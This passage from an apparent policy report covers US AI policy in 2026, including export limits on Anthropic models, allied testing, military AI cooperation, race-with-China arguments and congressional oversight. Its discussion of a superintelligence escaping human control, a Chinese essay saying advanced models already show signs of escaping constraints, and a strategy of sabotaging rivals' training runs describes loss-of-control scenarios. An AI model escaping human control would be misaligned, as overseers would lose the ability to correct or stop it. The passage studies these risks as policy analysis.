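The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence more closely than any other group of allies. They find it easier to share warnings about AI than to share the models. On 22 June 2026, ten days after Lutnick's letter, the heads of their cyber security agencies published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform cyber attack and defence within months, and urged organisations to use AI to find their own weaknesses first. Two of the six signatories were American officials, and their government was then stopping organisations in the other four countries from using Anthropic's strongest models for this purpose.

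In late August, the five countries' interior and security ministers met in Sydney. In their communiqué, Five Country Ministerial (2026), they committed to "enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed what might make a model need extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from exercises in which officials talk through an imaginary AI emergency. The promise is vague, since the ministers did not name any models or dates, and interior ministers do not run US export controls.

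In NSPM-11, Trump told the DNI to study threatening foreign AI, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies "as appropriate". The strategy has no deadline. The DNI's study covers foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American competitiveness, and the White House text does not exempt allies. An official who thought the EU's AI Act hurt American companies could read it as a reason to study the EU as well as China.

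Allies also build and buy military AI together. AUKUS, the 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, is best known for submarines but also covers AI. The three countries worked together on AI development in a 2023 trial in England, where they jointly operated drones and ground vehicles and exchanged the AI models that ran on them. NATO instead bought from an American contractor in 2025, acquiring a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its military headquarters.

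### From common norms to exports

The Biden administration's main diplomatic effort on military AI was the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it agree that military AI must comply with the law of war and that a responsible human chain of command must remain accountable for it. They also commit to measures such as testing systems throughout their lives and being able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. It had 47 endorsements by November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). The think tank CNAS pointed out in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that the declaration is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed set of rules.

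Trump does not seem to have withdrawn the US endorsement of the declaration, but there is little sign of activity under it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* describes the help that members gave each other as work "previously done". The United States has also stopped supporting similar efforts. In February 2026, it and China both declined to endorse the outcome of an international summit on military AI in Spain. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, counted 40 endorsements, down from more than 60 at the previous summit. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some other countries hesitate. According to Just Security, the administration also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, saying it risked creating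 "a global governance regime".

Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes this as a shift from global leadership towards isolationism. That description fits US diplomacy but not trade policy, because Trump wants allies to use more American AI. His Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025 ordered a programme to promote exports of "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department launched the programme that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

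Companies apply in groups to the US Department of Commerce's American AI Exports Program. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that selected groups can get faster export-licence reviews and priority for federal financing, and that Chinese companies and technology are excluded. US officials offer the selected groups' packages to foreign buyers from what the department calls a "menu". The department had received 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

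*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes the official in charge as saying in March that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". Three months later, the department cut those allies off from two of the best American models.

The Biden administration had also restricted technology that allies wanted. In its last weeks, it introduced a tiered scheme for exports of advanced chips, which caused some "disquiet" among allies, according to an expert quoted in Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that the rule also covered model weights. But allies could read and dispute the rule because it was published, whereas Lutnick acted through a private letter to one company.

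| Biden-era commitment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI | US endorsement apparently stands, with little activity |
| Support for the summits on military AI | The US did not endorse the 2026 outcome |
| NSM-25's aim of building international rules | Trump rescinded the memorandum and left this aim out of its replacement |
| Testing with allied AI institutes | Continues, but depends on what companies choose to share |
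| Five Eyes cooperation on AI's security risks | Continues, with a new promise of access to models |

### Testing by national institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the most important allied tester. In April 2026, it found that a preview version of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says the institute has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, Americans also benefit from its findings.

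The institute has no power to make developers share their models. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, although comparable American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The same month, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

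British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to please the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relies on the testing institute for more than two years "unserious". However, Anthropic has not explained its decision, and OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. Anthropic's next major launch will better show whether it has changed its policy.

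### The June cut-off seen from abroad

Before the restriction, about 200 institutions in 15 countries could use the preview version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Al Jazeera. No European bank was among them, Reuters reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The EU negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, then lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

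Britain asked the White House for an exemption over the first weekend and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. At the G7 summit in France a few days later, delegates and Lutnick discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the models. In their joint statement, the leaders committed mainly to studying the effects of frontier AI on jobs, productivity and financial stability, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

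Lutnick exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, all of them American, according to Chatham House. The exemption covered their foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws even though Canada's cyber agency could not.

French President Emmanuel Macron called the restriction "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed "over-reliance" and said his country would be at fault only if it failed to diversify. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the US government was treating Europe as an enemy.

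The immediate damage was probably small. The models had been out for only three days, so few companies could have depended on them yet, and Anthropic's American customers lost Fable too. Other models remained available. The European Commission said it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A cut-off would do much more harm to a hospital or tax office that had relied on a model for a year.

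The episode also showed allies that neither an alliance nor a contract guarantees access. A German company could have a valid agreement with Anthropic and still lose the service overnight, because Anthropic has to obey US export law.

### Building alternatives

On 16 June, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral, a Paris company. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that he also said the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace Palantir. Lecornu linked both decisions to the events of recent days, but an agency can hardly choose a new data platform in four days, so at least part of the plan must have been older.

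Other governments had also started making plans before June, and events in June strengthened the case for them. In April, Britain announced a plan to develop its own AI hardware, and Technology Secretary Kendall warned in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing. Newsday reported that the European Commission had unveiled its package to boost European AI before the G7 summit.

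Having its own model protects a country against only some kinds of cut-off. If a French ministry runs a Mistral model in a French data centre, no American company can switch it off. But the data centre probably uses American chips, and the ministry will need more of them when it wants a better model. The ministry may also have to accept weaker performance. One analyst quoted by Al Jazeera describes Mistral as the EU's only major home-grown competitor at the frontier.

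That trade-off looks reasonable for work that must continue in a crisis, such as processing benefit claims. It looks worse for cyber defence, where attackers may use the best model they can get. A ministry could use an American model for most tasks and keep a local one, regularly tested by its staff, as a backup. Florian Douetteau, who runs the French AI company Dataiku, similarly told businesses in The Edge Singapore (2026) that it was no longer reasonable to rely on a single foreign model.

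### Tight control and unpredictable control

There is a serious security case for making allies wait for access. Every organisation with access to a model like Mythos has staff whose accounts an attacker could steal, and US officials cannot vet all of them. Once someone uses the model to write a working attack, nobody can take the attack back. A delay also lets US agencies repair their own systems first. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) quotes a defence of the refusal: "It's America making sure the technology is protected."

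European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen replied that the two sides use each other's technology and that their financial systems are interconnected, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). If a bank in Frankfurt cannot find a flaw in its payment software, an attacker who finds it may also disrupt service for the bank's American customers. Chatham House says that denying allied testing institutes access to a model leaves everyone with less evidence about its dangers.

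This disagreement is about how many allies should have access, but unpredictable access would be a problem even if Lutnick had been right to restrict the models. Allied companies cannot make plans that depend on a supplier they may lose on a Friday evening, and the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), a Deutsche Bank analyst told clients that lasting restrictions would hurt American technology companies, whose valuations depend on selling worldwide. Risk analysts at RANE expect Chinese developers to gain foreign customers.

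So far, allies have mostly hedged against relying on American AI rather than abandoned it. In the same month that the US cut them off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The EU also kept asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer, told Axios that governments would work with American companies where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells one of the alternatives, but his description fits what governments have done.

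The United States could keep tight control and still lose fewer customers by publishing its criteria for trusted countries and companies, giving notice before withdrawing access, and letting existing users keep an older version of a model while it investigates a new one. Urgent cases would still need an exception to the notice period. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates, made a similar request, telling Axios that partners should help set common standards instead of having them "imposed". The August 2026 framework could have provided the criteria, but the administration has not published it.

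### Britain's proposed compact

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister after the June cut-off, wants a broader agreement. In September, he proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a deal on AI. He presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

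On 30 November, he called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was responding partly to a warning from the AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

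- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham used "human control" mainly to mean that people should be able to understand and stop AI that improves itself. He did not propose that a person approve each military strike, so the compact would not settle the questions that Directive 3000.09 leaves open.

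Britain also offered other countries the institute's expertise, and the institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This may be more useful than the compact, because a government could adopt a good test without waiting for a summit. But the institute needs models to test, and Anthropic had withheld one less than three months earlier.

The Manchester summit is not until November 2027, and developers will probably have released several generations of models by then. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Burnham's timetable could change dramatically. Getting American consent is a bigger obstacle, given how the administration voted at the UN. Trump has already backed internal controls and outside auditors in his Accord with six companies, so he might accept a compact with similar measures. Burnham's second aim would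 be harder for him to accept, because reports under the Accord go to company boards, not to governments or the public.

### What joint operations need

Military allies cannot wait for a global agreement, because their forces may have to fight together while using different models. For example, American and British officers might share a headquarters, with each side using its own model to look for enemy missile launchers.

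The United States and Britain first have to decide what data to share. The American model runs on a secret network in a cloud that serves only US federal customers, so British officers normally cannot log in. The two countries could exchange their models' findings instead, but if both models process the same intercepted message and report a launcher at the same crossroads, officers may mistake the two reports for independent confirmation. Each finding therefore needs a record of its sources and of the model version that produced it.

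The two forces also need common tests. They could run both models on the same set of labelled images, with results like these invented ones:

| | Launchers missed | Lorries mistaken for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 5% | 1% |
| British model | 15% | 0.2% |

Given these results, the officers should trust a British alert more, because the British model rarely mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but they should be less reassured when it finds nothing. They would have to repeat the test whenever either side changed its model. That could be often, because Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of release. The standard testing methods that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 might help, if the NSA and the DNI let allies see them.

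Different legal limits are harder to reconcile. Britain has joined a 1977 treaty that requires it to review new weapons for legality, and a later one that bans cluster bombs. The United States has joined neither, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. On autonomous weapons, Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" and the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both phrases are loose enough to allow most joint operations, but the two countries could still disagree during an operation about whether a particular drone meets these requirements.

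Allies can reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand which tasks each country's forces may carry out and building those limits into shared software. If an American commander's system assigned a British drone to a strike that British rules did not allow, the software would have to block the assignment and offer it to another unit. The political declaration calls for legal reviews and testing, but nothing this specific.

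Allies also need their own terms on surveillance, because the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI set for the Pentagon protect only Americans. If Britain shared its residents' phone records with a US agency, neither company's limits would stop the agency from using a model to profile those residents. Britain would have to ban such profiling as a condition of sharing the records.

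## The race with China and the nuclear and space comparisons

Biden and Trump disagreed about safeguards, exports and allies, but both justified their AI policies by citing competition with China. Their officials and advisers often compared AI with the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. The bomb comparison favours building AI before a rival does, or negotiating treaties to contain it, while the Moon landing comparison favours setting a public goal and a deadline and providing a large budget.

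### The race in four documents

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced NSM-25 in a speech to military officers, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024). He mentioned nuclear weapons and space flight mainly to explain how AI differs from them. He said AI was developing faster, experts disagreed widely about where it was heading, and private companies led the work. He concluded that the government had to get better at using what companies had already built. In his view, a rival with weaker models could still win by deploying them sooner. Sullivan also argued that safeguards would speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use tools they don't trust. His example was the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

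A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a far more ambitious proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which called for Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a manufacturer's queue. The proposal assumes that a country can acquire AGI at a particular moment, and that it matters a great deal who acquires it first. Congress does not appear to have created the programme.

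Trump's advisers preferred the comparison with the space race. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), they wrote that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". They argued that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and so called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI. The space race is an odd precedent for less regulation, because the United States reached the Moon through a government agency that took about 4% of federal spending at its peak, not by removing rules that held back private companies.

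In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, the November 2025 executive order that created the mission, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

### How AI differs from the bomb and the Moon landing

| | Atomic bomb | Moon landing | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the technology | The government | The government, which paid contractors to build it | Private companies |
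| Can rivals count the inputs? | Largely: uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to produce | Partly: rockets and launch sites are visible | Partly: chips and data centres, but not ideas or data |
| How fast rivals copied it | The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States | No other country has landed people on the Moon | Often within months |
| Finish line | A working bomb, though an arms race followed | Landing a man and bringing him home | None agreed |
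| Civilian uses | Power and medicine, mostly separable from weapons | Few for the landing itself, many for satellites | The same model can serve a bank and an army |
| What verification needs | Inspecting nuclear sites and counting missiles | Very little, since others could track the flights | Knowing what data centres are computing |

The race argument is hard to test because the race has no finish line. President Kennedy set a goal in 1961, landing a man on the moon, that everyone could see the country meet in 1969. The Action Plan sets a goal of "global dominance" but does not define a level of dominance at which the country could slow down. Officials can therefore use the race to justify haste whether American companies are behind, level or ahead.

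Private ownership of AI companies also weakens both comparisons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could decide where his scientists lived and what they told each other. A President who wants an AI company to change course has to persuade it, pay it or find a legal power over it, and the company has customers besides the government.

The nuclear comparison works better for inputs, because the most capable models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. But companies around the world also buy these chips for ordinary business. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas a nuclear bomb always requires uranium or plutonium.

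### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a science programme, not an attempt to build AGI. Trump told the Department of Energy to create a platform that combines its supercomputers with commercial cloud services and the government's scientific data. Researchers are meant to use it to train specialised scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. For example, a materials scientist could have a model propose thousands of alloys and a robotic laboratory make the most promising ones. The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, but that would be difficult to measure.

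Members of the administration compared the programme in scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, as McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics, but its funding does not support the comparison. Scientific American pointed out that Trump's order set no budget and came amid massive cuts to research grants. The order also repeatedly makes the work depend on available money from Congress. The Manhattan Project consumed about 0.4% of US economic output, equivalent to roughly $120 billion a year in today's economy.

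The two projects also differ in purpose. The Manhattan Project had one secret product, while the Energy Department's project is meant to address at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from nuclear fusion to semiconductors, and universities and companies can take part. The department had 60 days to list the challenges. It was supposed to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them by 21 August 2026 and send the President a first annual report by 24 November.

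The comparison may still have influenced the decision to put the Energy Department in charge. Trump noted in the order that the Manhattan Project was a basis for the department and its national laboratories. But those laboratories have supercomputers and long experience of secret work, so they would have been a sensible choice anyway.

### The case for a decisive lead

Some advocates of a race want much more than faster science. They expect companies or governments to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. Their argument has four steps:

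1. The first country to control superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over the others.
2. If the United States doesn't build it, China probably will.
3. Neither country can trust the other to hold back.
4. The United States should therefore build it first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared the advantage expected from AI to that of nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He later refused the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of Claude.

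The argument can hold even for someone who fears the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a President who sees a 10% chance that an American superintelligence would escape human control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if he holds back. He considers a Chinese superintelligence as disastrous as losing control of an American one, because it would either escape control or leave the United States at China's mercy, so building first looks to him like the smaller risk.

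The first step is the most doubtful. For the lead to be decisive, military capability would have to jump suddenly, and the new AI would have to stop a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons. If AI improves gradually, a country a few months behind can keep adapting. The second and third steps can also be self-fulfilling, because an American project aimed at military dominance gives China a reason to start its own.

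### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects the Commission's Manhattan Project analogy and instead compares the present situation to the nuclear standoff that followed the project. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time.

Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a similar deterrent called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which neither power tries to build AI that would dominate the other because its rival would sabotage the attempt. The rival would start by spying, and could then secretly tamper with training to make the model worse than expected. After that, it could openly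 attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, with missiles as a last resort. The paper argues that this threat is already credible, because burying a data centre would take years and still not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a secret AI laboratory in the desert would fail because satellites would see it, many of the best researchers are Chinese citizens, and China would not passively let the United States finish. The paper also calls for governments to track advanced chips as they track uranium, to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states.

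*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, takes the proposal seriously but warns that it could lead to military escalation, because only the threat of missile strikes would be left if developers became very good at stopping hackers and other saboteurs.

A dangerous training run is also much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has begun training its next model in Texas. The result might be a better office assistant or a system that can do AI research by itself, and the company may not know which until it tests the model. Sabotaging every large training run would mean attacking ordinary business, but if China waits for proof, it may act too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, but deterrence would then need much the same verification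 as a treaty.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that these assumptions make racing irrational. If superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, China has a reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. If the technology could overpower a foreign army, it would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. And if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same power over other Americans, which could end the democracy the race was meant to defend.

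They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. These are their illustrative payoffs, arranged to match their description of the game:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/9, so the President would need to be only about 11% confident that China will hold back.

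This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If a President valued racing alone at 9, he would need more than 50% confidence in China. If he valued it at 12, he would race whatever China did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think even the winner faces war, loss of control or the end of democracy. Someone who expects the winner to manage those dangers would choose a higher number. The main disagreement is therefore about how safe winning would be, even among people who agree that China is untrustworthy.

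Verification could raise *p*. Katzke and Futerman argue that arms control works best when military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart and the technology is not spread throughout the economy. They concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but expect a superintelligence project to meet both because it would need enormous, visible data centres.

Events since 2024 have made that less likely. The models that most worried US officials in 2026 were commercial products. Anthropic sold one version of its June model to the public and limited the other to cyber defenders. An inspector who counted the chips in its data centre would not know which abilities the company was training. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed fewer chips. Inspectors would probably have to see some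 of the training itself, and companies and governments would resist that.

Other researchers doubt that a race is inevitable or safe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that armies want exactly the capabilities a moratorium would stop, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made.

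### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the American lead changed considerably during 2026. In April, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence then found that the performance gap had shrunk to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the figure at about 3%.

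Two months later the gap looked much wider. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, or 28% less. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), explains that the firm had changed its tests in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one.

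Much of the sudden change therefore came from the test, but the new result may still be right. When most models do well on a test, their scores bunch together and hide differences on harder work. Developers can also train for published questions. Qi, who works in AI in China, thinks the new index may have exposed a gap that the old one missed.

There are also reasons to think the lead is really growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing US export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Qi adds that American companies may be pulling ahead by using AI to improve AI. But *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts only three American developers at the frontier and dozens of strong ones in China, so a setback at any one company would matter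 less for China.

A policy based on the size of the gap would have had to change direction twice in 2026. Eight or nine months is a better planning figure than any of the percentages because officials can compare it with how long they take to deploy a model.

### Adoption or invention?

ChatGPT took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot portal. A delay that long would use up most of an eight-month lead over Chinese models. An army that deployed a Chinese model on the day of its release could have nearly the same capability as the Pentagon at the same time.

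Sullivan's warning about slow deployment rested on this reasoning, and so does the Action Plan. It identifies the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, and recommends that every federal employee whose work could benefit have access to a frontier model. On this view, the country whose clerks, engineers and soldiers use AI well will win, even if another country invented it.

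China's strategy suits this kind of contest. With limited access to the best chips, its companies have concentrated on cheap, open models that are "good enough", according to DW. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, but that worldwide use of Chinese models was rising rapidly. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target for more than 70% of the country to use AI devices and agents by 2027.

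Adoption can replace invention for some uses of AI but not for others. A model that is eight months old is usually good enough for summarising reports, but in cyber defence, an agency with an older model might miss a flaw that an attacker finds with a newer one.

There is little public evidence of how the Chinese military uses AI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used the company's AI. Tenders show what units want to buy, and the vehicle may never enter service. China publishes nothing like the Pentagon's count of GenAI.mil users, so outsiders cannot tell which military is adopting AI faster. The Action Plan recommended that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies regularly assess this question. A public summary of their assessments would be better evidence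 for urgency than a comparison with Apollo.

### What China says about the risks

China's government has set ambitious goals for AI while also warning about its risks. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China also co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and its officials met American experts in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks, as Sullivan noted in his speech.

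In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The warning matters for Katzke and Futerman's argument because countries have a reason to hold back only if their leaders believe that winning is dangerous. But the essay doesn't commit China to slowing down, and China could use the same fears to argue for limits on American companies alone.

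Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai analyzed NSPM-11 in a June 2026 paper, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*. They argue that Trump left the industry lightly regulated but took more control wherever AI touched national security, rather than simply moving from deregulation to regulation. They expect access to the best models to depend increasingly on a country's or company's relationship with Washington, which could divide the world into technology blocs.

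The researchers' main military worry is that if both sides' models process information faster during a crisis, officers may mistake a local clash for the start of a larger conflict. Nuclear powers have established channels for communicating in such moments, but the researchers find no mature equivalent for military AI. They also expect one country's faster adoption to push others to catch up. A companion article, Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), cites a Pentagon official's statement that US forces used the Maven targeting system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, a figure a Chinese general could use to argue for more AI funding.

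The Fudan researchers write at length about American military AI but very little about China's, so their account of which country is pressuring the other is one-sided. Their point about crisis channels doesn't depend on that account, and both governments could act on it without agreeing to limit any technology.

### One race, opposite policies

Biden and Trump both used the race with China to defend their policies on AI safety. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that testing and safeguards would help the United States stay ahead because officials would adopt AI they trusted. Trump's advisers wrote that he had rescinded Biden's "dangerous actions" on his first day because regulation would hold companies back. Either side could be right about a particular rule, since a short test that catches a serious fault speeds up adoption and unread paperwork slows it down. The race argument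 does not help officials tell which rules will speed up adoption.

Policy on chip exports reversed even more sharply. In the same October speech, Sullivan previewed Biden's worldwide limits on advanced chip exports, which were meant to protect the American lead. Trump's Commerce Department dropped those limits in May 2025, and that December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Supporters of such sales also cite the race with China, arguing that Chinese developers who depend on American chips have less reason to buy from Huawei. Opponents answer that the chips would help those developers catch up.

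The Trump administration has also drawn opposite conclusions from the race within a year. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, called it an "unforced error" not to meet foreign demand for American AI, since other countries would turn to rivals. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's two best models, partly over fears that Chinese or Russian intelligence would get them. To choose between those policies, he needed to estimate how much the models would help a Chinese spy and how many foreign customers the cut-off would drive away, and comparisons with the bomb and the Moon landing could not provide those estimates.

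## How Congress and federal watchdogs check the agencies

The President and his appointees write most of the rules on federal AI and usually decide whether an agency has followed them. Congress, its auditors and a few semi-independent watchdogs provide the outside checks. Only Congress can force an agency to change course, and it normally has to pass a law or withhold money to do so.

| Who | What they can examine | What they can do |
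|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony, including classified material for the committees responsible | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, draft laws, refuse money |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records across most of the government | Publish findings and recommendations |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, and contractors' documents under subpoena | Recommend changes, refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
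| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones | Advise agencies, report to Congress and the President |

An agency can reject a GAO recommendation, but it must tell Congress within 180 days what action it has taken. After that, the recommendation's effect depends on how hard a congressional committee pushes for it.

### What the auditors have found

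Recent audits have mostly examined whether agencies have procedures for AI, with much less attention to how often the models are wrong. GAO's 2025 review of 11 agencies counted their uses of generative AI, and its 2026 work on privacy found gaps in OMB's guidance. In January 2026, GAO also reported that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the VA and GSA were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. The same month, the VA's inspector general warned that the department's health service had no formal way to track and resolve risks to patients from the general-purpose chatbots its clinicians could use.

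Inspectors general cannot enforce their findings. When managers at the Small Business Administration disputed that their fraud-detection pilot was high-impact, the inspector general could not overrule them.

Agencies also have a poor record of complying with AI requirements. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI authorities. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required inventories. Some may have done the work without publishing it, in which case outsiders could not have known.

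### Duties that outlast a President

The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, directs OMB to require civilian agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. This requirement expires after five years, around the beginning of 2028, unless Congress renews it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on AI and update it every two years, and requires agencies to publish plans for following it.

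A President therefore cannot simply abolish the inventories or leave agencies without guidance, but he can change most of the guidance's content. The high-impact category, the seven minimum practices, the limits on waivers and the civilian chief AI officers all rest on M-25-21, so a new OMB director could remove them with another memorandum. The no-disable rule and the ban on unlawful AI surveillance in NSPM-11 are just as easy to revoke, although the laws that make the surveillance unlawful would remain.

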